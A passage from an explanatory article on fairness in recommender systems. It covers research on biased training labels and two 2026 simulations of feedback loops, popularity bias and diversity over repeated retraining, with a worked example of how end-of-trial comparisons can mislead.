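The rule raises accuracy by six percentage points, although it appears to lower it by six. In 2019 Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl proved that, for several kinds of bias in the training data, learning under this rule recovers the classifier that is most accurate on the true labels. In the same year Michael Wick and colleagues varied the amount of bias in controlled experiments. When they scored classifiers in a way that accounted for the bias, the conflict between fairness and accuracy disappeared, and sometimes the two improved together.

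Both results depend on assumptions about how the records went wrong. If the second group did like the film less, and its records were complete, recommending the film to everyone would reduce accuracy, just as the test indicates. This limitation is serious for recommenders because groups often differ in taste. An operator could check whether these two groups differ by showing the film to a random sample of each and comparing their reactions.

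### What happens after several rounds

Two simulations published in 2026 follow what happens over time when a recommender retrains on reactions to its own suggestions.

*On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, by Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, describes a simulation in which each user picks one of 30 recommended items at random and usually rates it at about four stars. The system adds the ratings to its data, retrains and recommends again. The researchers repeated this for about 50 rounds with eight algorithms. They also tested two kinds of re-ranking, one that favours less popular items and one that matches the popularity of the items each user usually chooses.

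On the dense MovieLens 1M data, re-ranking reduced popularity bias across the range of settings, but the effect was notable only at high settings. On the sparse data from the review site Epinions, re-ranking often had little effect. The most accurate algorithms tended to cover less of the catalogue, but user-based nearest neighbours and one neural model combined wide coverage with medium to high accuracy.

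Holzleitner and colleagues do not report how re-ranking affected accuracy. Their accuracy scores would be hard to interpret anyway, because the hidden test data come from user records that include choices made from the recommendations. The simulated users give favourable ratings to whatever they pick, so the recommendations they pick then count as evidence that the system was right. After 50 rounds, these picks make up about a third of the average MovieLens user's record and almost 60% of the average Epinions user's.

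The second simulation, in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), varies how often users follow recommendations instead of choosing for themselves. It starts from the purchases of about 1,000 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 Last.fm users. At the end of the simulation, users who relied more on recommendations could appear to have more varied habits than those who relied on them less. But individual variety fell over time with every recommender, however much users relied on it.

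For example, suppose everyone starts by playing 40 artists a month. After a year, heavy followers of recommendations play 30 and light followers play 25. Comparing the two groups at the end of the year would suggest that recommendations broaden listening, although both groups now play fewer artists than when they started.

A short trial of a fairer recommender could mislead in the same way. Three weeks, the length of LinkedIn's test, may be too short for users with rare tastes to build up records the system could learn from. A longer trial would also need a separate model for each half of the users. If both halves trained the same model, choices from the fairer lists would gradually change what the other half saw, and the difference between the halves would shrink.
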